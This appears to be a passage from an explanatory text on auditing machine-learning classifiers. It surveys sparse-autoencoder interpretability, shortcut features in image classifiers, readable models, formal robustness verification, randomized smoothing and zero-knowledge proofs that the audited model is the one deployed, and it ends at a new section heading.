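In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of values in the layer. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read the inputs that activate each feature most and write a label for it.

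A label is a hypothesis about what the feature does. Barez and colleagues list three tests for it:

- Removing the feature should remove the corresponding behaviour.
- Activating the feature alone should produce that behaviour.
- The effect should be limited to the concept in the label.

Features in different layers can form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. To trace circuits in language models, researchers replace part of every layer with sparse features and follow how each feature contributes to later ones. In an 18-layer model, the replacement version made the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers can make the two match exactly on a given prompt by copying some values from the original and adding a correction at each layer, but the circuit doesn't explain those corrections.

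### An audit of a photo classifier

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined single neurons instead of autoencoder features. They mainly studied ResNet50v2, a public classifier that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. They wanted to know what the classifier relies on to recognise an ox.

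For each neuron, the program collected the 30 images that activated it most and cropped them to the relevant part. It passed the crops through a version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, which represents both as vectors that can be compared. It then averaged the 30 vectors to describe the neuron. The researchers could type "palm tree" and find the neurons whose vectors were closest to the phrase's vector. To discount chance resemblance, they subtracted each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase. A separate method estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score for "ox".

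The first list of labels included horns, hooves, grass and ploughing, but some of the neurons that mattered for "ox" matched none of them. When the researchers looked at the images that activated these neurons, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which tend to appear with oxen in the collection. The method thus led them to properties that were not on their list, which counterfactual testing alone cannot do.

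They then listed valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, and compared every relevant neuron with both lists. ResNet50v2 used neurons for rough fur and horns, but also for palm trees, Indian people and carts.

To check this, they used an image generator to make pictures with these spurious features and no ox, and compared the classifier's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real ox photographs. When the pictures had only one of the features, the scores separated the two sets almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). When the pictures had all three (a person pulling a cart under palm trees), the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the five highest-scoring categories for more than half of them.

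A second classifier, VGG-16, had neurons for carts and savanna but apparently none for palm trees, and its "ox" score changed much less on the pictures with palm trees. The findings about the neurons had therefore correctly predicted a difference in behaviour. But the researchers changed only the pictures, not the neurons, so the test confirms the criterion without proving that the classifier applies it through the labelled neurons.

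They extended the search to 26 other categories and found that all of them relied partly on spurious or background features. Examples include snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African-American person for "steel drum". These results rest on labels and contribution scores, and the published check with generated pictures covers only the ox.

### Removing the faulty neurons

Dreyer and colleagues intervened on neurons in a VGG-16 network they had trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions. They listed concepts from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving) and searched the neurons with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

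Some neurons matched valid signs such as a blue-white veil. Others responded to red skin and blue plasters, which counted strongly toward "other". Some responded to rulers, which counted slightly more toward melanoma. None of the test images with plasters or reddened skin showed a melanoma, so the shortcut would have looked harmless in an ordinary test.

The researchers removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they dropped the affected training images and retrained the network with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints added at random. Both remedies improved accuracy on clean images, raising it for melanoma from 71.4% to 72.8%.

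They then added the artefacts to clean test images. Removing the neurons had barely reduced the classifier's sensitivity to these artefacts, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. The remaining neurons most likely also carried information about red skin, like the backup unit in the earlier example. An operator who reports deleting the faulty neurons should therefore also have to show that the classifier no longer responds to the artefact.

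### Shortcuts inherited from a pretrained model

Many developers start from a network that someone else trained on a huge collection of images and train only a small classifier on top. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied whether such networks bring shortcuts with them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people.)

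A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and captions, had an accuracy of 88.6% averaged over the two classes. The data combined the NIH collection, which had only negative X-rays, with a GitHub collection that had both positives and negatives. The classifier labeled every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images, or 40%. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

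The researchers then traced why PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar. In the examples they show, the similarity came from text printed on both images. They could find this without knowing which collection an image came from. But the text would also have been a shortcut for a network trained from scratch on such data, so this case doesn't establish where the fault began.

A more informative experiment used ordinary photographs. The researchers built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish on three general pretrained networks, and compared them with a network trained on labels in the usual way. They added the same logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures that also showed people, and rebalanced the categories.

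| Underlying network | Trucks | Trucks with a logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only the classifier built on CLIP lost much accuracy when the logo appeared. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and words in a picture help with that task. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same picture, which rewards attention to whatever is in the middle, often a person. The networks' training methods had already favoured certain features before anyone trained the truck and fish classifiers.

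Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with a logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures was 85.2%. Removal worked much better here than for the melanoma classifier, possibly because it was done early in the network, before later layers could copy the information.

An auditor who sees only the data and weights that a hospital added could miss a shortcut inherited from the pretrained network. The same shortcut may affect every classifier built on that network, so Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the network itself. A hospital usually can't do that and would have to compensate in its own classifier.

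### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

If autoencoder features match the concepts a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the activations. Some probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. The others used the raw activations and five standard methods, including logistic regression.

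The researchers tested whether adding the autoencoder to the standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It also did not help on average when data were scarce, one class was rare, or many labels were wrong.

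They also tested eight tasks on shifted data, such as text in another language. The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature labelled as objects and materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant, the AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024. The labels were useful in this case, but in the wider study simple methods found spurious correlations and faulty data about as well.

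Nobody knew the true features in that study. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features and scores how well each method detects them using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88, and logistic-regression probes averaged 0.974 on the most frequent features. The comparison favours the probes, because they had labels for every feature and the autoencoder had none. It still shows that an inspector who has labelled examples of a suspected criterion should use them.

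### Features that the autoencoder misses

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. They gave each of four kinds of autoencoder room for exactly 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, where some features occurred thousands of times more often than others, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. That would usually pass as a fair reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

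This is a serious problem for an audit. Random queries tend to miss a moderation classifier's rule about a phrase that appears in one post out of 10,000, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary posts may miss it too. However, we don't know how features are arranged in a real network, and they may be easier to recover than random directions. The results also depended heavily on the autoencoder's design. When all features were equally common, the best autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered 3 out of 3,200.

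For real activations, the researchers made three types of deliberately handicapped autoencoders. The feature directions were random and fixed in the first type, and could move only slightly from their random starting points in the second. In the third, the patterns that activated each feature were random. If the usual scores measured whether an autoencoder had discovered meaningful features, these versions should have scored badly.

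| Measure | Normal training | Handicapped versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic score for interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Some of its features may still be real, but an auditor given a list of clearly labelled features needs other evidence, such as the results of intervening on the features that a finding depends on.

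Barez and colleagues also note that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain the autoencoder with another random seed, although frequent and clear ones tend to survive. They add that a specific feature can absorb a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" does. An auditor who relied on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the property was absent.

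### Labels that fit loosely

Even a real feature may have a misleading label. SemanticLens chooses labels from a list written by a person, so a neuron gets either the closest entry or no label. Many neurons in VGG-16 responded to several unrelated things, which no single phrase can describe. In a test of how faithfully labels described neurons, SemanticLens averaged 0.54 in its best configuration, compared with 0.59 for an older method, CLIP-Dissect.

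In the ox audit, for example, Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 as responding to long-furred animals on green grass, but elsewhere they trace the feature for Indian people to a neuron with the same number in the same layer. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both. An auditor would have to look at the images, because the two labels lead to quite different conclusions about fairness.

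### What defenders of these methods claim

Defenders reply that the comparisons with probes test autoencoders on the wrong task. Barez and colleagues agree that probes and other supervised methods are more direct when the inspector knows which concept to look for. They see autoencoders as tools for exploring a network when nobody knows which features exist. The ox audit supports the general idea of searching a network's parts for surprises, although it used neurons rather than autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues say that their results don't rule out other uses of autoencoders.

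Some of the technical problems may be solvable. Researchers have begun to train a language model together with its autoencoder and force the feature directions to stay at right angles, which makes the split into features unique. Because this changes the model, it helps developers who plan for inspection more than it helps auditors of a finished classifier.

As of 2026, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present autoencoder features as one workable description of the activations rather than the true one. They recommend reporting how many features are inactive, duplicated or unstable across seeds, and testing important features by intervention. They also describe newer tools, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one study they cite, software agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with such tools than with transcripts of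 its conversations. Most of this evidence concerns language models, and their survey includes no comparable body of tests for the small classifiers that hospitals and agencies use.

### Choosing a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) opposes relying on explanations of opaque models for decisions that seriously affect people. She argues that explaining such models after training perpetuates bad practice, and that developers should build models people can understand from the start. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule she proposed in 2019, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. According to the survey, this would probably exclude black boxes from nearly all such decisions.

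The best-known example comes from pneumonia care. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Their model had the form

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

with some extra terms for pairs of inputs. Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, for example one showing how risk changes with age. This allows more complicated patterns than a single weight per input, but the contribution of each input is still visible.

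The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. A hospital that used the score to send such patients home would have taken away the care that made them low-risk, and a held-out test would not reveal this danger.

Researchers had already found the asthma rule in the 1990s, in a set of readable rules learned from pneumonia data. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because, although they could have corrected for asthma, they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the network had learned.

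With a readable model, doctors can see the asthma term and change it. Deleting asthma from the data before training is less reliable, because inputs correlated with asthma, such as certain medicines, could reproduce part of its effect. Doctors still have to recognise the term as a problem, and the printed curve alone does not show why asthma patients survived.

### How much accuracy readability costs

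Whether a readable model is a good choice depends on the kind of data. Tables of patient records or benefit files have columns that people already understand, so a model can add up their effects and stay readable. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, the readable model performed slightly better than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.84 for logistic regression. This result from one dataset may not hold for every table, but a welfare agency can run the same comparison on its own data at little expense.

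Building a readable model is harder for photographs and scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a lesion can appear anywhere in the picture. A model with a weight for every pixel would be simple in form but not understandable. The network has to build its own features, and developers can at best make these clearer. Dreyer and colleagues found no conflict between clarity and accuracy. The more accurate ResNets tended to have clearer neurons, and a training penalty on activations made neurons clearer by every measure they used. But a network with clear neurons can still rely on unsound criteria. The melanoma classifier that relied on red skin was trained with such a penalty.

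For text, the autoencoder probes give a rough idea of how much performance is lost by making a classifier readable. A probe that uses 16 labelled features is far easier to read than one that uses all the raw activations, but it was somewhat less accurate on average and often less reliable on shifted data. Its readability also depends on labels that may be wrong. Gao and colleagues' language models, whose weights are mostly zero, are readable at a deeper level, but the researchers expect such models to remain less capable than the best ones.

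Rudin's proposed rule would therefore be easiest to apply to tabular data, where developers can often build a readable model and compare its accuracy with the original's. For images and text, it is much harder to prove either that an equally accurate readable model exists or that none does. A developer who tries ten readable models and finds them all less accurate has not proved that no better one exists, so a regulator would have to decide how thorough a search is enough.

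## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Verification usually requires white-box access, because the program that searches for the proof uses the network's weights. The program may prove the property or refute it by finding a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. If the program runs out of time or its method is too coarse, the property remains undecided.

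The standard property is local robustness, which concerns one input x, such as a particular X-ray, and a small number ε:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here F(x) is the class that the network chooses. The property holds if the class stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than ε. Researchers study it because an attacker can often alter a network's answer with changes too small for a person to see. Testing can't establish the property because there are too many pictures to try. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by at most one step of brightness already gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures.

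### Bounds worked out by hand

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units. Both units compute ReLU(x), the common function that replaces negative values with zero, and the output is the first unit minus 0.9 times the second:

z = h₁ − 0.9h₂

Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that z is positive. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. Both units lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so z is at least 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14 and at most 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.24. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails, although the true output is 0.1x and lies between 0.04 and 0.06. The range is too wide because the method allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0.6, which can't happen when both have the same input.

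Linear bounds avoid this by expressing each unit in terms of x. For these inputs both units equal x exactly, so z = x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which is at least 0.04.

The bend in ReLU at zero makes other cases harder. Let x lie between −0.4 and 0.6, and suppose we want to prove that z is never negative. No single line matches ReLU over this range, so the program encloses it between two lines:

ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.6(x + 0.4)

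The lower line is valid for any a from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives

z ≥ ax − 0.54(x + 0.4) = (a − 0.54)x − 0.216

The best choice is a = 0.54, which gives z ≥ −0.216. This linear bound is much tighter than the interval bound of −0.54, but it still does not prove the property.

The program can now split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, both units equal x and z = 0.1x. If x is negative, both units are zero and so is z. The output is not negative in either case, which completes the proof. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

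They can also split the range of the input. In the first example, intervals are enough if we cut the range from 0.4 to 0.6 into five equal pieces, because the lowest piece gives z ≥ 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.004. Cutting each of 3,072 pixel values into five pieces would give 5^3072 combinations, too many to check, so for large networks splitting on the units makes more sense.

### A hard problem in the worst case

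Each ReLU unit is either active or at zero, so verifying a network with n of them can require checking 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, so no method is likely to avoid this kind of growth for every network. A proposed solution is quick to check by running the input through the network, but no known method always finds one quickly.

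Their proof turns a famous hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can check one condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the sum n. A further step deals with inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

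This result doesn't mean that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible cases per network, but the program could ignore many of the units. The program's running times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, nine years later, three programs each settled all 186 standard tasks on these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. Four programs also settled all 100 tasks that the competition built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

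The hardness result also applies only to methods that must always reach an answer. Interval bounds, for example, are quick to compute for any network, but they fail to prove many properties that are true.

### How much current programs can settle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition. The organisers run all the programs on the same tasks, using rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main sets of tasks. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 main sets, with 3,373 tasks in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182. The table gives its results for six of the sets.

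| Inputs | Weights in each network | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft positions and speeds (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
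| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its size, the kinds of non-linear function it contains, and the set of allowed changes to its input. The transformers have far fewer weights than VGG-16, and their builders had already made them shallower and narrower than usual, but they contain more kinds of non-linear function. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change.

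The 94% is the share of these tasks that were proved, not the chance that a hospital could verify its own classifier. Almost a third of the tasks come from the tiny sentence networks, and without them the share is 91%. For several of the photo sets, the builders removed tasks that a basic method could prove, which makes the remaining ones harder than average.

Many of the networks were also trained to be easier to verify, which tends to lower their accuracy. One of the newest sets uses networks trained with the best current methods of this kind. One network classified 83.5% of small photographs in ten categories correctly, and was both correct and provably robust for 66.0% of them against changes of up to two steps of brightness (ε = 2/255). A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight steps, was correct for 57.2% and provably robust for 35.5%.

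### Mistakes in the proofs

Anyone with the network can check a refutation by running the counterexample. A proof that no counterexample exists has no such simple check, so an outsider has to trust the program that produced it. The organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They rejected one answer from the winner and none from the runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

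Some errors may go unnoticed. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while no other program proved more than 123. This could be a real advance or a bug. Ten of ACT's answers on other sets were rejected, and false proofs are hard to detect on the transformer set because its builders had removed most tasks with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having every program write out its proof in a form that other software can check.

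Rounding is another difficulty. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can change the result. An input very close to the boundary between two classes may therefore get a different class on different hardware. The organisers made their decisions reproducible by fixing the software versions and the hardware on which they checked counterexamples. A hospital that runs its classifier on another machine has no assurance that borderline cases will get the same class.

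### Randomised smoothing

Instead of analysing a large network, developers can wrap it in a procedure that is easier to reason about. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the most likely class with probability p_A and the next most likely with probability p_B, then g returns the same class for every image within a distance of

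R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

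The formula comes from asking which classifier would be easiest to flip, among all those that give the first class to 90% of the noisy copies. It turns out to be one with a straight boundary at right angles to the change. If the image moves a distance d towards that boundary, the share of noisy copies in the first class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

This probability stays above one half when d is less than 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the proof doesn't require knowing the weights and works for networks of any size.

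Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the developers estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee is probabilistic only because of this estimate. At 99.9% confidence, a procedure that certifies 1,000 images may give, on average, up to one false certificate. Unlike the bounds on failure rates that auditors get from random queries, each valid certificate covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker.

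Certifying a large radius takes many samples. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 2.5σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for both prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

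More noise gives larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on large photographs in 1,000 categories, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of the images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certificate at that radius. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so an operator who certifies g and then deploys the original classifier to save time has no guarantee.

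### Choosing the property to prove

A proof covers only the property that somebody specified. For example, the pneumonia classifier from earlier computes z = 2.94 × tag + 2.20 × patch. On an X-ray with a hospital tag but no cloudy patch, the tag is +1 and the patch is −1, so z is 0.74 and the classifier wrongly reports pneumonia. If both inputs may change by up to 0.1, z can fall by at most 0.51, to 0.23. Because z stays positive, the classifier is provably robust to changes of this size on this X-ray, even though its answer still depends on the tag.

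To prove that the tag is irrelevant, we must vary it over its whole range while keeping the patch fixed. Then z runs from −5.14 to 0.74, so the answer changes and the program refutes the property. On a real X-ray, the auditor could allow any values for the pixels in the corner where the tag appears and fix all the others. Robustness checkers can handle this, but the result covers only that X-ray and that corner. The counterexample might also be a meaningless pattern that no hospital prints. If the shortcut is instead a slight difference in sharpness between scanners, it isn't confined to a corner that the auditor could vary.

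Such properties are easiest to write when the inputs already have a meaning. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties applies when an intruding aircraft is more than about 56,000 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft, and it limits the score that the network may give to the advice that there is no conflict. Nobody can write a similar rule that defines the appearance of pneumonia in terms of pixels.

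Researchers therefore use substitutes for meaning, which also have gaps. For the sentence tasks, they reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers. The property to be proved is that the classifier assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box around those versions. A proof does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence. In another set of tasks, a model generates sheared versions of handwritten digits, and a proof covers only the versions it can produce. Even physically realistic changes can be tiny. One set of tasks for indoor robots uses camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

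*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to inputs that mix continuous and discrete values, as benefit files do. A certificate can then cover more kinds of change, but someone still has to decide which changes should not affect the result.

A natural fairness property is that two files which differ only in the person's sex always get the same decision. The sex swap in Rotterdam tested this on the files that the reporters had, whereas a proof would cover every possible file. Such a proof requires comparing two runs of the same classifier, which the competition's standard language for properties could not express directly until a new version came out in 2026. The program must also track how the two runs are related, because bounding each one separately would lose precision, as it did with the two hidden units. One of the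 competing programs, NNV, has an extension for fairness, but none of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe states a fairness property, so the competition results are little guide to how well such proofs would work.

Auditors can also require that an output move in only one direction as a given input increases. A rule that a history of asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk of death would have exposed the dangerous pattern in the pneumonia data, but someone would have had to think of the rule first. The competition already includes properties of this type, and the winning program refuted all 50 in a new set for the ACAS Xu networks.

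A proof that changing only a person's sex never changes a model's output may still mean little for fairness. The newest French benefits model has this property automatically because it does not receive the person's sex, but it could still flag men and women at different rates. To prove a limit on that difference, the auditor would also have to specify how common each kind of file is among men and among women, and the proof would hold only as far as those figures matched the real population.

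## Cryptographic proof of which model was audited

An auditor can examine a model thoroughly and still not know whether it is the one in use. Owners often refuse to hand over the weights, which they treat as trade secrets, or the training data, which may contain medical records. An auditor who relies on the owner's measurements instead has to trust that they are accurate. In the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, cars ran software that behaved differently during tests, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same deception is possible with a classifier.

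*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of older solutions. If the owner publishes the data, the random seed and the weights, anyone can repeat the training, but nothing stays secret. A third party could inspect everything in confidence, but both sides would have to trust it, and few organisations have the necessary expertise and security. Several parties could also compute jointly on data that none of them sees in full, but training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, might require them to exchange five petabytes of data at a cost of $450,000. A cryptographic proof avoids these problems because the owner does the calculation alone and anyone can check the result.

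### Sealing the model

A cryptographic commitment binds the owner to a specific model or dataset without revealing it. In a simple version, the owner runs the model's weights and a long random string through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The owner publishes the fingerprint and keeps the weights and the string private.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) requires a commitment to be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the owner cannot later produce different weights that match it. The random string makes the commitment hiding. Without it, someone could guess the weights of a small model, hash each guess and look for a match.

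### The audit step by step

1. The owner commits to the weights and publishes the commitment. From then on, the owner cannot switch to other weights without breaking the match. The commitment does not show whether the model is any good or whether anyone uses it.
2. The auditor supplies the test data. Since the weights are already fixed, the owner cannot adapt them to data that arrive afterwards.
3. The owner runs the committed model on the data and returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the auditor sends the files of 500 men and 500 women, and the owner reports that the model flags 10% of the men and 15% of the women. The proof guarantees that the committed weights give these two figures on these 1,000 files.
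4. When the owner later uses the classifier on a real case, the decision comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The person affected can check this against the published commitment.

Without the last step, an owner could pass the audit with one model and use another. Balan and colleagues give the example of a provider that charges for a large model but answers with a cheaper one. In Rotterdam, such a proof could have shown whether the model reporters examined had also scored the recipient the city flagged in 2018. If an operator supplies no proofs with its answers, an auditor must rely on statistical tests of the model's identity, which the next section covers.

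The auditor usually learns the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) suggest that an owner who wants to hide the architecture can pad the network with dummy units and layers.

### How to check a calculation without seeing the weights

A proof system must be complete, meaning an honest owner can always prove a true statement, and sound, meaning a dishonest owner has only a negligible chance of proving a false one.

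To build a proof, the owner rewrites the classifier's calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. A scale factor takes care of decimals. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.41 becomes 410. The function that replaces negative values with zero is neither a sum nor a product, but its result is easy to check. If a unit's weighted sum is a and the owner claims that its output is c, three conditions are enough:

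c × (c − a) = 0, c ≥ 0, c ≥ a

The equation allows only c = 0 or c = a, and the two inequalities select the larger.

Checking every such line would take as long as running the model. Many systems therefore use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a long sum to a few random checks. Suppose the owner claims that the four values of

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂

with each x equal to 0 or 1, add up to 11.

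1. The owner adds up f over both values of x₂ and sends the result, g(x₁) = 2 + 7x₁. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11, picks a random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 30.
2. The owner sends h(x₂) = f(4, x₂) = 9 + 12x₂. The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 30, picks another random number, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 69.
3. The auditor checks that f(4, 5) is also 69.

If the owner had claimed a total of 12, g would have to be a false line, such as 2 + 8x₁. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly have different values at a random number. At 4, the false line gives 34 instead of 30, and the owner has to justify 34 with another false line, and so on until the last check exposes the error. Zhang and colleagues' system draws from more than 10¹⁹ numbers, so the owner is very unlikely to escape detection by chance. A sum over k such variables has 2ᵏ terms,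 but checking it takes only k rounds.

In a real audit, f contains the secret weights, so the auditor cannot calculate the final value. Instead, the owner opens the commitment at that single point. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) points out that sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge, so a complete system must also hide the intermediate values. Most systems derive the random numbers from a hash of the owner's messages, so the owner can publish one proof that anyone can check later.

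### What proofs cost

The table gives published figures for four kinds of proof. The researchers used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| What the owner proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on 45,222 records | Three-layer network | 40 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| A fairness score (FairZK) | 47 million weights | 343 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
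| One explanation (ExpProof) | Two hidden layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds |
| One training step on one image (ZkAudit) | MobileNet v2, a compact image network | 47.5 to 328 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

The first row shows the most direct audit, which proves the model's decision on every record. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a single laptop core as a comparison for their own method. Proving the decisions of a logistic regression, the kind of model CAF uses, took about 5 seconds for the same records. Such proofs are therefore already practical for small classifiers that use tabular data. Proofs for large models take much longer. The largest example Zhang and colleagues cite is zkLLM, which takes 15 minutes on graphics cards to prove one inference of a language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 queries would take over ten days.

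### Proving fairness from the weights alone

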